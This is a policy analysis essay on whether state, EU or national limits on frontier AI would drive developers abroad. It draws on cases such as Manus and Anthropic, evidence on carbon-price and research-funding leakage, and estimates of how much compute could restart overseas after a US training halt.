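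California's rules also apply to companies based outside the state. Fortune reported that Wiener called the prospect of companies fleeing SB 1047 a "tired argument", because the bill would have applied to any business offering its services to Californians. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing used to train its models, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and does not mention where the developer has its headquarters. The US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate a company with no connection to it, but a developer with millions of Californian customers has an obvious connection. A developer based in San Francisco would probably have to leave the state and stop serving people there to escape SB 53.

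Other American states offer less refuge from regulation than they did in 2024. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI safety laws, as California does, and the legislators behind all three laws have jointly called for companies to agree to slow development of more powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

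Suppose a company makes a profit of 10 in a market, and complying with a new rule there would cost it 2. It would keep 8 by staying and nothing by leaving, so a threat to leave is credible only if compliance would cost more than 10. Moving its headquarters saves nothing, because a company that still sells in the market must pay the 2 as well as the cost of the move.

The same arithmetic explains why companies delay products more readily than they leave. If a new feature would add 1 to the profit from that market but cost 3 to make compliant, the company saves 2 by withholding it and keeps everything else it earns there. The calculation may change a year later, once lawyers have worked out what the rule requires and compliance costs less.

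Fines can make a threat to quit more credible. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's annual worldwide revenue. If the company in the example has worldwide revenue of 400, the largest fine is 12, which is more than it earns in that market. A company that expects to comply, but sees a 10% chance of being fined that much by mistake, should add 1.2 to its costs. This brings the total to 3.2, and staying is still much better than leaving. A company that can't comply at all would expect to pay the 12, so it would do better to quit. Altman described roughly that situation in 2023.

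Some rules do depend on where the work happens, and companies can escape those by moving the work. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, for training on its photographs, but dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The EU's AI Act is meant to close this gap. According to its preamble, providers selling models in the EU need a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever they trained the models. A ban on training models above a certain size, or a local limit on electricity use, would usually depend on where the work happens, so it would be easier to escape.

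A company can also move its headquarters and leave most of its operations where they were. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas in protest at a state law about gender identity in schools. Both did, so companies do sometimes carry out such threats. But neither was mainly an AI developer at the time, the law put no burden on their products, and SpaceX kept its large rocket factory near Los Angeles.

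### Manus, and an invitation to Anthropic

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. The Chinese company Butterfly Effect developed it, and the business moved to Singapore in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The American investment firm Benchmark had backed Manus that year, just as new US rules began to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Manus probably moved for access to American money and customers. If so, it was responding to American rules that treat companies differently by nationality, rather than fleeing strict AI regulation in China.

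The move seemed to have worked at first, when Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. But *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities soon began an investigation and later ordered the companies to reverse the deal on national security grounds. Meta had insisted that the purchase complied fully with the law. From the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems. On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data they had generated with its AI. In China's state-run press, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026) called the reversal rare for such a prominent cross-border deal.

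Manus was therefore still subject to Chinese control after it left China. A government can put pressure on a company that has moved if its founders, employees or technology still have ties to the country. The Chinese order blocked Manus's sale to an American buyer but didn't bring the company back to Beijing, which suggests that moving a company may be easier than selling it afterward. Manus was also easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it built its agent largely on other companies' models and had no large training cluster of its own.

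In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in telling Anthropic that foreign nationals could no longer use its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, then wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore establishing Anthropic in Europe, with legal certainty, capital and access to the market. He admitted that people would doubt it could be done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

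Anthropic does not appear to have threatened to leave or to have accepted the offer. By July 1 the United States was allowing foreign access again (Knudsen 2026, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*). Moving would have been difficult even if the restriction had lasted, because running its best models from Vienna with European staff would have required Anthropic to give foreign nationals the access that the order prohibited. A home government can therefore use export controls to restrict a technology's relocation as well as its sale abroad.

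### The case that the threats matter anyway

The companies' best reply is that large developers are the least likely to leave, so their staying shows little about anyone else. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size, so if the market in the example earns a small company only 1, a compliance cost of 2 is enough to keep it out. It could stay out without threatening to, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Investors can also put their next fund into startups elsewhere, and a large developer can keep its offices where they are while it builds its next data center in another country. None of these decisions would appear in a list of companies that left.

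The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against SB 1047, warning of a "chilling effect" on AI investment and small business, Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener answered that the bill covered only the "absolute largest models" and promised an amendment to make this clearer, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. SB 53 does more to spare small companies, since its fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The argument is stronger against the AI Act, which places some duties on small providers too. Testing it would require comparing where founders start AI companies and where investors fund them before and after each law.

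A threat can also succeed without being carried out, if legislators soften the law in response. The EU's final AI Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of classing them all as high-risk, which was close to what OpenAI wanted. Time magazine later reported that OpenAI had been lobbying for this since 2022. Altman's threat in London can't have caused the change, because committees of the European Parliament had backed separate duties for such models about two weeks earlier. Governments can also worry about losing an industry when no company has threatened to leave. Later in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules, partly to help European developers such as France's Mistral.

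SB 1047 became weaker before Newsom vetoed it, but the known influence on its text came from ordinary negotiation. Wiener dropped a planned state oversight body after taking suggestions from Anthropic and others, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Members of Congress had also urged a veto, so warnings that companies would leave were one of several pressures. The replacement, SB 53, relies on disclosure and is easier to comply with.

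If the warnings softened regulation, the effect may not last, because the companies disagree about what they want. In October 2026 Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*).

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest sign that a company's location has bargaining value. Altman helped win approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, by assuring him that OpenAI would stay and expand in the state, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Asianet Newsable. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, although the review was supposed to protect a charity. Bonta also obtained safety conditions, including one that lets a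 committee of the nonprofit's board halt a model's release. We don't know whether those conditions would have been stricter if OpenAI had been unable to leave.

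## How much activity moved when other industries were restricted in one place?

In fields with longer records than computing, restricting an activity in one place has usually moved less of it than people predicted. Studies of Europe's carbon price have mostly found that little or no pollution moved to other countries. Crackdowns on crime in one area help neighboring areas about as often as they harm them. When the US government limited funding for embryonic stem-cell research, few scientists seem to have left the country. The main exception is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. In the late 1990s, growers in Colombia planted about as much new coca as growers in Peru and Bolivia gave up.

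### Europe's carbon price

Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has required power stations and large factories to hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The number of allowances is limited, and companies can trade them, which gives emissions a price.

Economic models give widely different estimates of how much production such policies would move. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed predictions for the emission targets of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. The predicted leakage rates ranged from below zero to 100%.

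They then measured what multinationals did, since these companies already have sites abroad and should be the quickest to move production. The data covered 1,122 multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014, and 261 of the companies were subject to the EU ETS. If carbon pricing caused leakage, Europe's share of a company's emissions should have fallen faster in those 261 than in the rest. It did not, even in energy-intensive companies, and the results rule out a leakage rate above 14% between a company's own sites.

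That design would miss a European company losing customers to a foreign rival. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for this kind of leakage in trade data, including the carbon emitted in making the traded goods, and found no evidence of it. Carbon costs differed enough across their industries for an effect to show. In preliminary work, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they put these costs at 0.1% to 50% of a product's price.

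Some studies do find that activity moved. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite one that found Kyoto targets cut the exports of countries that had them by 14%, while the carbon in those countries' imports from countries without targets rose by 8%. They cite another that found the EU ETS led German companies to invest more abroad, though the increase came mainly from a small group with relatively little invested in plant and machinery. In *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade and employment and affect where companies put their plants. These effects were small compared with general trends and strongest in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

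Measured leakage is so low partly because Europe gave many allowances away to prevent it. According to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch consultancy, by the end of 2009 about 60% of the industrial sectors assessed, with 95% of the emissions, were on course to qualify for free allowances. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tons a year, allowances cost €10 each and the factory gets 80,000 of them free. It pays €200,000 a year instead of €1 million. If it closes and moves abroad, it generally loses the free allowances, so it saves only the €200,000. If it stays, it still gains €10 for every ton it cuts, because it can sell the allowance or avoid buying one. The free allowances therefore reduce its incentive to leave by 80% without weakening its incentive to cut emissions.

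Allowances were also cheap for much of the period, at times below €10, and a steelworks is expensive to abandon. Companies responded in ways other than moving. OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the system cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no measurable economic harm to the companies.

These findings may not hold at today's prices. Allowances have become much more expensive since 2018, and the data in most of these studies end before then. The EU has also been giving fewer allowances away. It still gives more free allowances to industries at risk of leakage than to others (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis 2024, *A positive trade-off*), so even recent data don't show what would happen if those industries had to pay for all their allowances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest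 differences in carbon prices".

### Crime and coca

In 2009, Guerette and Bowers tested a common criticism of local policing, that crackdowns only move crime nearby. They reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks and lighting. Of the 574 observations of what happened to other crime, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed benefits spreading beyond the target.

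The 26% measures how often any displacement appeared, however little, so it is not a leakage rate. It also includes offenders who changed their methods or targets without going elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, says reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it treats the figures as a general guide. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare quantities, less crime usually moved to other places than was prevented. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

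Many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity, and an offender who loses one may not look for another. Offenders also don't know exactly where a crackdown ends, so they may avoid nearby streets too, much as foreign companies reportedly avoided all of Amsterdam during its partial halt on data centers.

Coca is different because buyers still want cocaine after a government destroys a crop. The shortage raises the price of the leaf, which encourages farmers elsewhere to plant. In the 1990s Peru, with American help, intercepted flights carrying its coca products to Colombia, and Bolivia later uprooted much of its crop. From 2000 the United States paid for heavy aerial spraying in Colombia. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated the area under coca, in hectares, as follows:

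| Country | 1995 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115,000 | 43,000 | 50,000 |
| Bolivia | 49,000 | 15,000 | 28,000 |
| Colombia | 51,000 | 163,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 215,000 | 221,000 | 158,000 |

Between 1995 and 2000, Peru and Bolivia lost 106,000 hectares of coca and Colombia gained 112,000, which gives a simple leakage rate of 1.06. Over the next four years, Colombia lost 83,000 hectares and the other two gained 20,000, a rate of 0.24. Neither rate accounts for what would have happened anyway. Colombian traffickers had their own reasons to want a supply closer to home, armed groups protected the fields, and a change of survey method in 1999 may account for part of Colombia's increase. But the same crop in the same region produced very different rates, so a single episode is a poor basis for predicting the next. Colombia's coca area has since grown well past its 2000 level,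 so the lower rate didn't mean lasting success.

### Embryonic stem cells

Frontier AI depends on skilled researchers as well as equipment, so a restriction on science may be a closer comparison than one on steel or coca. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to existing cell lines, which are self-renewing cultures. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money. The policy lasted until March 2009.

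Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early articles on these cells. Their baseline was RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not affected by the policy. Compared with the rest of the world, and allowing for the trend in RNA interference, American output was 59% lower than expected in 2002 and 2003 and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Leading universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners recovered best, the universities apparently because they found other money.

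*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall decline in US research on these cells. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published through 2010. The United States produced 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and more than its 29% share of other stem-cell research. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found an early lag, but Vakili and colleagues' data run three years longer and include all papers on the subject, not just those that built on a few early discoveries.

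The policy had a clearer effect on the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, Moon and Cho (2014) report that the American share of papers on new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on how the cells turn into other types rose from 25% to 31.6%. However, there were very few papers on new lines, and counts as small as 2 out of 8 and 5 out of 36 would produce the 25% and 13.9% shares.

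Much of the affected work received new funding inside the United States. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004, several other states followed, and research became concentrated in the states that funded it. Some work went abroad through collaboration. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had foreign co-authors, who were disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. An American could leave the restricted step to a partner in Britain or Israel without changing jobs, much as Chinese AI developers rented chips in Malaysia while keeping their staff at home. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had made it a good field to enter.

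Few scientists emigrated. The best-known one who did was Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Britain in 2001. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, notes that political uncertainty had led Pedersen to decide to leave before Bush announced the policy. Levine also surveyed 378 stem-cell researchers and 1,029 other medical researchers. Capitol Weekly reported that the stem-cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely as the others to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year.

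Most of those offers can't have led to moves. Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, traced researchers through the addresses on their papers. Among scientists who changed cities, those working on human embryonic stem cells were a little more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the increase was not statistically significant and soon reversed. The shift toward California was larger, with the share of these stem cell scientists moving there rising from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then falling back to about 7%.

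Countries that restricted the research itself, often by making it illegal, lost more of it. Vakili and colleagues found that ten such countries, including Germany, Japan and France, together produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells. Public attitudes in those countries may explain part of the gap.

### When strict rules spread

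Leakage can be negative when strict rules spread. The political scientist David Vogel named one version of this the "California effect" in the 1990s. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them to keep selling in a large market, and other states then adopted the same limits. The research group ICCT (2017) uses the term "policy diffusion" when other markets later adopt a rule in this way.

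The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the EU and called the pattern the Brussels effect. A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may follow them everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making two. It may then ask its own government to adopt the rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Bradford expects the effect only where the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, the customers can't easily move and the company can't cheaply make a separate version.

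The main criticism is that the last condition often fails, and that lists of successes leave out the failures. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead ended its Irish subsidiary's contracts with about 1.5 billion users outside Europe, which kept them out of the law's reach. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, later withheld some of its Llama models from the EU but released them elsewhere. It is also hard to prove that a government copied an EU law because of market pressure, since trade agreements or its own voters could have led to the same law.

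Both effects depend on rules about products. A rule about local production, such as a moratorium on data centers, gives foreign producers no reason to change. Carbon pricing may be a partial exception, because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. They suggest that companies that develop cleaner technology for their European factories may also use it elsewhere.

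### What predicted high and low leakage

No study has tested the causes of leakage across all these fields, but some patterns recur. Activities with little fixed equipment moved more readily, as with the German companies that invested abroad, Bitcoin miners with machines in shipping containers, and coca, which needs only suitable land and a year or two to grow. The size of the added cost also matters. A carbon price is a minor expense for most manufacturers, and the evidence of movement comes mainly from industries where energy is a large share of total costs.

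Leakage also depends on how easily production elsewhere can replace what the restriction stops. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues model a company with factories in Europe and abroad. If the company can easily replace its European output with output from its foreign factories, a European carbon price shifts production abroad. If it can't, its costs and prices rise, customers buy less, and emissions may fall in both places. Bitcoin and coca are close to the first case, because buyers hardly care where either comes from. Leakage abroad is smaller when something inside the country replaces what was restricted, as state funding did for stem-cell research.

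Companies have less reason to move when they depend on selling in the place that restricts them. Carmakers couldn't escape California's limits by building cars in another state, because they still wanted to sell to Californians. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, didn't need access to the Chinese market to sell what they produced.

The strictness of the rule may matter most, and carbon prices are a weak guide to what a ban would do. Suppose a factory earns 10 a year where it is and would earn 4 a year abroad, after the cost of moving. A carbon price that costs it 2 a year leaves it with 8, so it stays. It would move only if the carbon price cost it more than 6. A ban leaves it with nothing where it is, so it moves abroad to earn 4.

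A ban also differs from a carbon price because the whole reduction at home comes from lost production, which someone elsewhere may replace. Under a carbon price, a factory can keep producing and emit less, and that part of the reduction leaves no lost production to replace. China's ban on Bitcoin mining fits this pattern. The estimated offset from American electricity use alone, 31%, was more than twice the upper limit of 14% for the EU ETS. The two figures measure different things, and mining is unusually mobile, so strictness can't explain the whole difference. A ban can also stop work that has nowhere else to go. If the factory in the example would lose money abroad, it would close under a ban, and its own production would not move.

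## How easily could frontier AI development move?

If a country banned the training of frontier models, a developer there could probably start a training run abroad within weeks, provided it could rent enough chips. Moving the rest of a leading developer's work would take years. About three quarters of the world's AI computing is in the United States, and other countries don't have enough suitable buildings and power to take over much of it quickly. However, frontier models seem to need less compute than outsiders had assumed, so a fairly small amount of rented hardware could be enough to continue training them.

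### Chips, buildings and power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its rival xAI. A developer that rents can send its next job to a different owner's chips without shipping anything. The owner of the chips could ship its servers abroad, as Bitcoin miners did with their machines, but it would need a building there with enough power and cooling and, for some destinations, an American export license.

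New chips are easier to redirect, because the supplier only has to deliver them to a different address. They also soon provide most of the world's AI computing power. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total keeps growing at a rate between these two, chips sold after a restriction takes effect will provide 75% to 83% of the world's AI computing power 18 months later.

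A displaced developer would still have to compete for those chips. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*. Once they arrive, installation is quick if a building is ready. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put new hardware into service, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks.

Data center buildings can't move, and new ones are slow to open. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how long a data center takes from approval to first operation. Just Security, drawing on the same model, put the time at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. The estimates are 34 months for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. These figures exclude site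 selection and early planning, and a large data center needs roughly another year to reach full capacity.

The wait for a grid connection is often the longest part of building a data center. It can reach ten years in the Netherlands and seven in Germany and Northern Virginia. Developers can save a year or more by generating their own power with gas turbines, which helped OpenAI open the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. But turbines are scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

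Building an AI data center in a second-choice country adds fairly little to the total cost, because 70% to 80% of that cost is computing equipment, which is priced similarly everywhere. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs an American data center about 5.5% of its lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. That loss would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Data centers in Finland, India and Canada must therefore be worth within about 5.5% of an American one, so a company banned from building at home would lose little by building in one of these countries. The model covers a 100 MW site, though, which is now too small for frontier training, and few countries can supply power for a much larger one.

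### Money, staff, security and customers

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI data centers that year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A company can't move the money it has already put into a building, but it can spend next year's budget elsewhere. Few places outside the United States could raise such sums themselves. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, 75 times the $667 million financing that Saudi Arabia's Humain recently announced. The Gulf's largest sovereign funds could pay for more, but an American developer that moved would probably still rely on American investors.

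It's hard to know how many researchers would follow an employer abroad. Few American scientists emigrated when the government restricted funding for stem-cell research. AI researchers may be even less willing to leave because of a halt, since some want a halt to be possible. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But signing doesn't commit anyone to stay, and the people most eager to continue may not have signed.

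Researchers without chips can't test their ideas, and chips without researchers have nothing useful to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If a developer keeps all its staff but can find only a tenth of its former research compute abroad, its progress falls to 0.1<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 35%, of the earlier rate. If it keeps all the compute but only a tenth of the labor, progress falls to 28%. The exponents are rough, but under any similar formula, a developer that moves only part of its operation slows down but doesn't stop. AI can also supply some of the labor in the formula. AI agents can work wherever there are chips to run them, so as they do more of the research, the reluctance of human staff to emigrate matters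 less.

A developer has to set up security again at each new site. It can rent a foreign cluster in a few days, but that is hardly enough time to vet the owner's employees or check who could copy the model's weights. In the Gulf, it would also have to plan for attacks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold after the fighting with Iran began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

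If a developer moved, its customers wouldn't have to, because they can use a model over a network, but losing them would be expensive. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue increases a data center's lifetime value by 8.5%, while building in the UAE instead of the United States increased it by only 3.5% before the war. If a fall in revenue has a proportional effect, losing about 2% of revenue would cancel the UAE's advantage.

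### Training, inference and control from a distance

A model can be trained far from its users, but inference sometimes works better near them. A server 10,000 kilometers away adds about 100 milliseconds to each exchange. Users would notice that delay in a spoken conversation with a chatbot, but not when an AI agent spends an hour writing software. As more people use agents for long tasks, more inference can move abroad too, except where the law requires a company to process data locally.

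Inference also has more possible destinations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centers in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The study distinguishes countries whose clouds have chips suited to training from those that have only chips suited to inference. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with GPUs, and all other countries together had 52. (A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs in one area.)

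The people who control a training run can be in a different country from the chips, as they were when Chinese developers trained models in Southeast Asia. This separation also means that foreign models can run on American equipment. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread.

A host government gains some influence because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, it can tax a data center, inspect it and require the operator to work with local partners. But it doesn't automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there. If an American developer trained a model in Finland, the Finnish government could inspect the building, but the American government would still have authority over the company. A halt that applied only to machines in the United States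 would not stop the developer's staff in San Francisco from directing the work there.

### Which countries could take the work

In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing, China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. The American share seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate, based on customs records, that the United States acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. According to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to have about 80% of world computing power by 2028. Bessent has a political interest in a high forecast, but the American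 share of computing power added in early 2026 was already close to that level.

The largest sites now under construction will not soon change this. In July 2026, companies were operating or building more than 60 very large AI data centers, most of them in the United States and only three in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives their combined computing power as about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a world total of about 44 million.

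How easily other countries could absorb displaced work depends on which country restricts it. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world adds as much AI computing about every two weeks as the entire European Union has, so other countries could soon accommodate most of the work displaced by a halt in Germany or France. A halt in the United States would be much harder to absorb, because the rest of the world combined has only a third as much AI computing as the United States, and most of it is already in use.

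Other countries have many data centers that weren't built for AI. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 GW of data-center capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with more than 24 GW in China, about 15 GW in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and about 2 GW in Latin America. By this measure the American share is only about half. But a developer can't simply fill an ordinary data center with AI chips, because modern AI servers often draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, and few older buildings can supply or cool them.

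China has plenty of electricity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap in AI. Chinese builders can also complete a 100 MW data center in 12 months. But China lacks chips. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate its computing power at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus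 2 in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Chinese factories can't close the gap quickly. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The main obstacle now is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. The shortage should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory by then, up from nearly three times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. If a large restriction in another country displaced computing, China could therefore take over only a small part of it, and Chinese developers already want more chips than they can get.

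### Falling compute needs

Most of the discussion above concerns moving a developer's entire computing supply, but a single model needs much less. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure was later clarified to include reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows a model's initial learning from text. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

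Completing such a run in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100 chips, or 0.14% of the world's AI computing in July 2026, so many sites outside the United States could do it. The DayOne campus in Johor, with the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips, would need nine days if one developer could use all of it. Horinger would need about 67 days if Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as on paper. A data center with 7% of the capacity of the largest is therefore too small to replace an American developer's whole supply, but large enough to train a model of the kind Kaplan describes.

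However, developers need computing power for more than the final training run. Anthropic probably had the use of more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Each total is at least 17 times what a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations requires. Developers use the rest to serve customers and to run experiments that help researchers learn how to train the next model. A developer that moved only its final run would still depend on experiments at home, or would have to keep using the methods it already knew. If a halt also stopped those experiments, each new model trained abroad would probably improve on the last by less.

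*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that developers can also spread a training run over many smaller sites, with some loss of efficiency. Displaced training would therefore not always need a single large data center.

### If the United States halted frontier training

Suppose the United States stopped all new training of frontier models within its borders. How much could restart abroad, and how soon, depends on these assumptions:

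- American companies may still use chips in other countries, and may still run existing models at home.
- Chip exports continue under the present rules.
- The world has 44 million H100 equivalents, as in July 2026. About 15% of them, or 6.6 million, are outside both the United States and China.
- Developers can rent 1% of those 6.6 million, or 66,000, at a few days' notice. (This is a guess, because nobody publishes a count of spare chips.)
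- Training a frontier model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

**Within a week**, one developer could copy its data and a partly trained model to the rented chips and resume training, which would finish in about 82 days. But those chips could support only one such run at a time across the industry, and several developers would want them. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 before any halt. If 5% of the chips were available instead of 1%, they could support five runs at once.

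Over the following weeks, companies could free more chips by exchanging work between countries. American cloud companies run data centers abroad that answer users' requests. They could move many of those requests to chips in the United States left idle by the halt, then use the foreign chips for training. Contracts, data laws and the need for fast responses would limit these swaps. But if they freed even a tenth of the 6.6 million chips, developers could run ten or eleven training jobs of this size at once. Because these swaps require no construction, they may be the quickest way for training to leave a country that halts it but still allows inference.

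**After 18 months**, most data centers approved because of the halt would still be unfinished, since they take 22 months on average even in the UAE. The 1 GW project in Abu Dhabi is due to take about 31 months from land clearing to full operation. New foreign capacity would come mainly from projects that were already under way when the halt began and that their owners could switch to training. A few new buildings might open in time. At the pace of the Abilene site, a company could have 147 MW running after 13 months. With as many chips per megawatt as Abu Dhabi's first phase, that would be about 186,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a training run in a month. By month 18, several developers could be training frontier models abroad, though with less compute for experiments than before.

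Other countries would need years to replace the whole American industry. They installed 22% of new AI computing in the first half of 2026. To take over the other 78%, they would have to install about 4.5 times as much as they do now. Even if half of the American share stayed to serve customers, they would have to install about 2.8 times as much. Long waits for grid connections and the shortage of turbines make either increase unlikely before the end of the decade.

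The results for the first week and for 18 months depend most on the first assumption. If the halt also covered American companies' work abroad, those companies could not legally carry out the run on rented chips, but a foreign developer could still use the same chips.

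## Would limits that cover only some countries simply move frontier AI work elsewhere?

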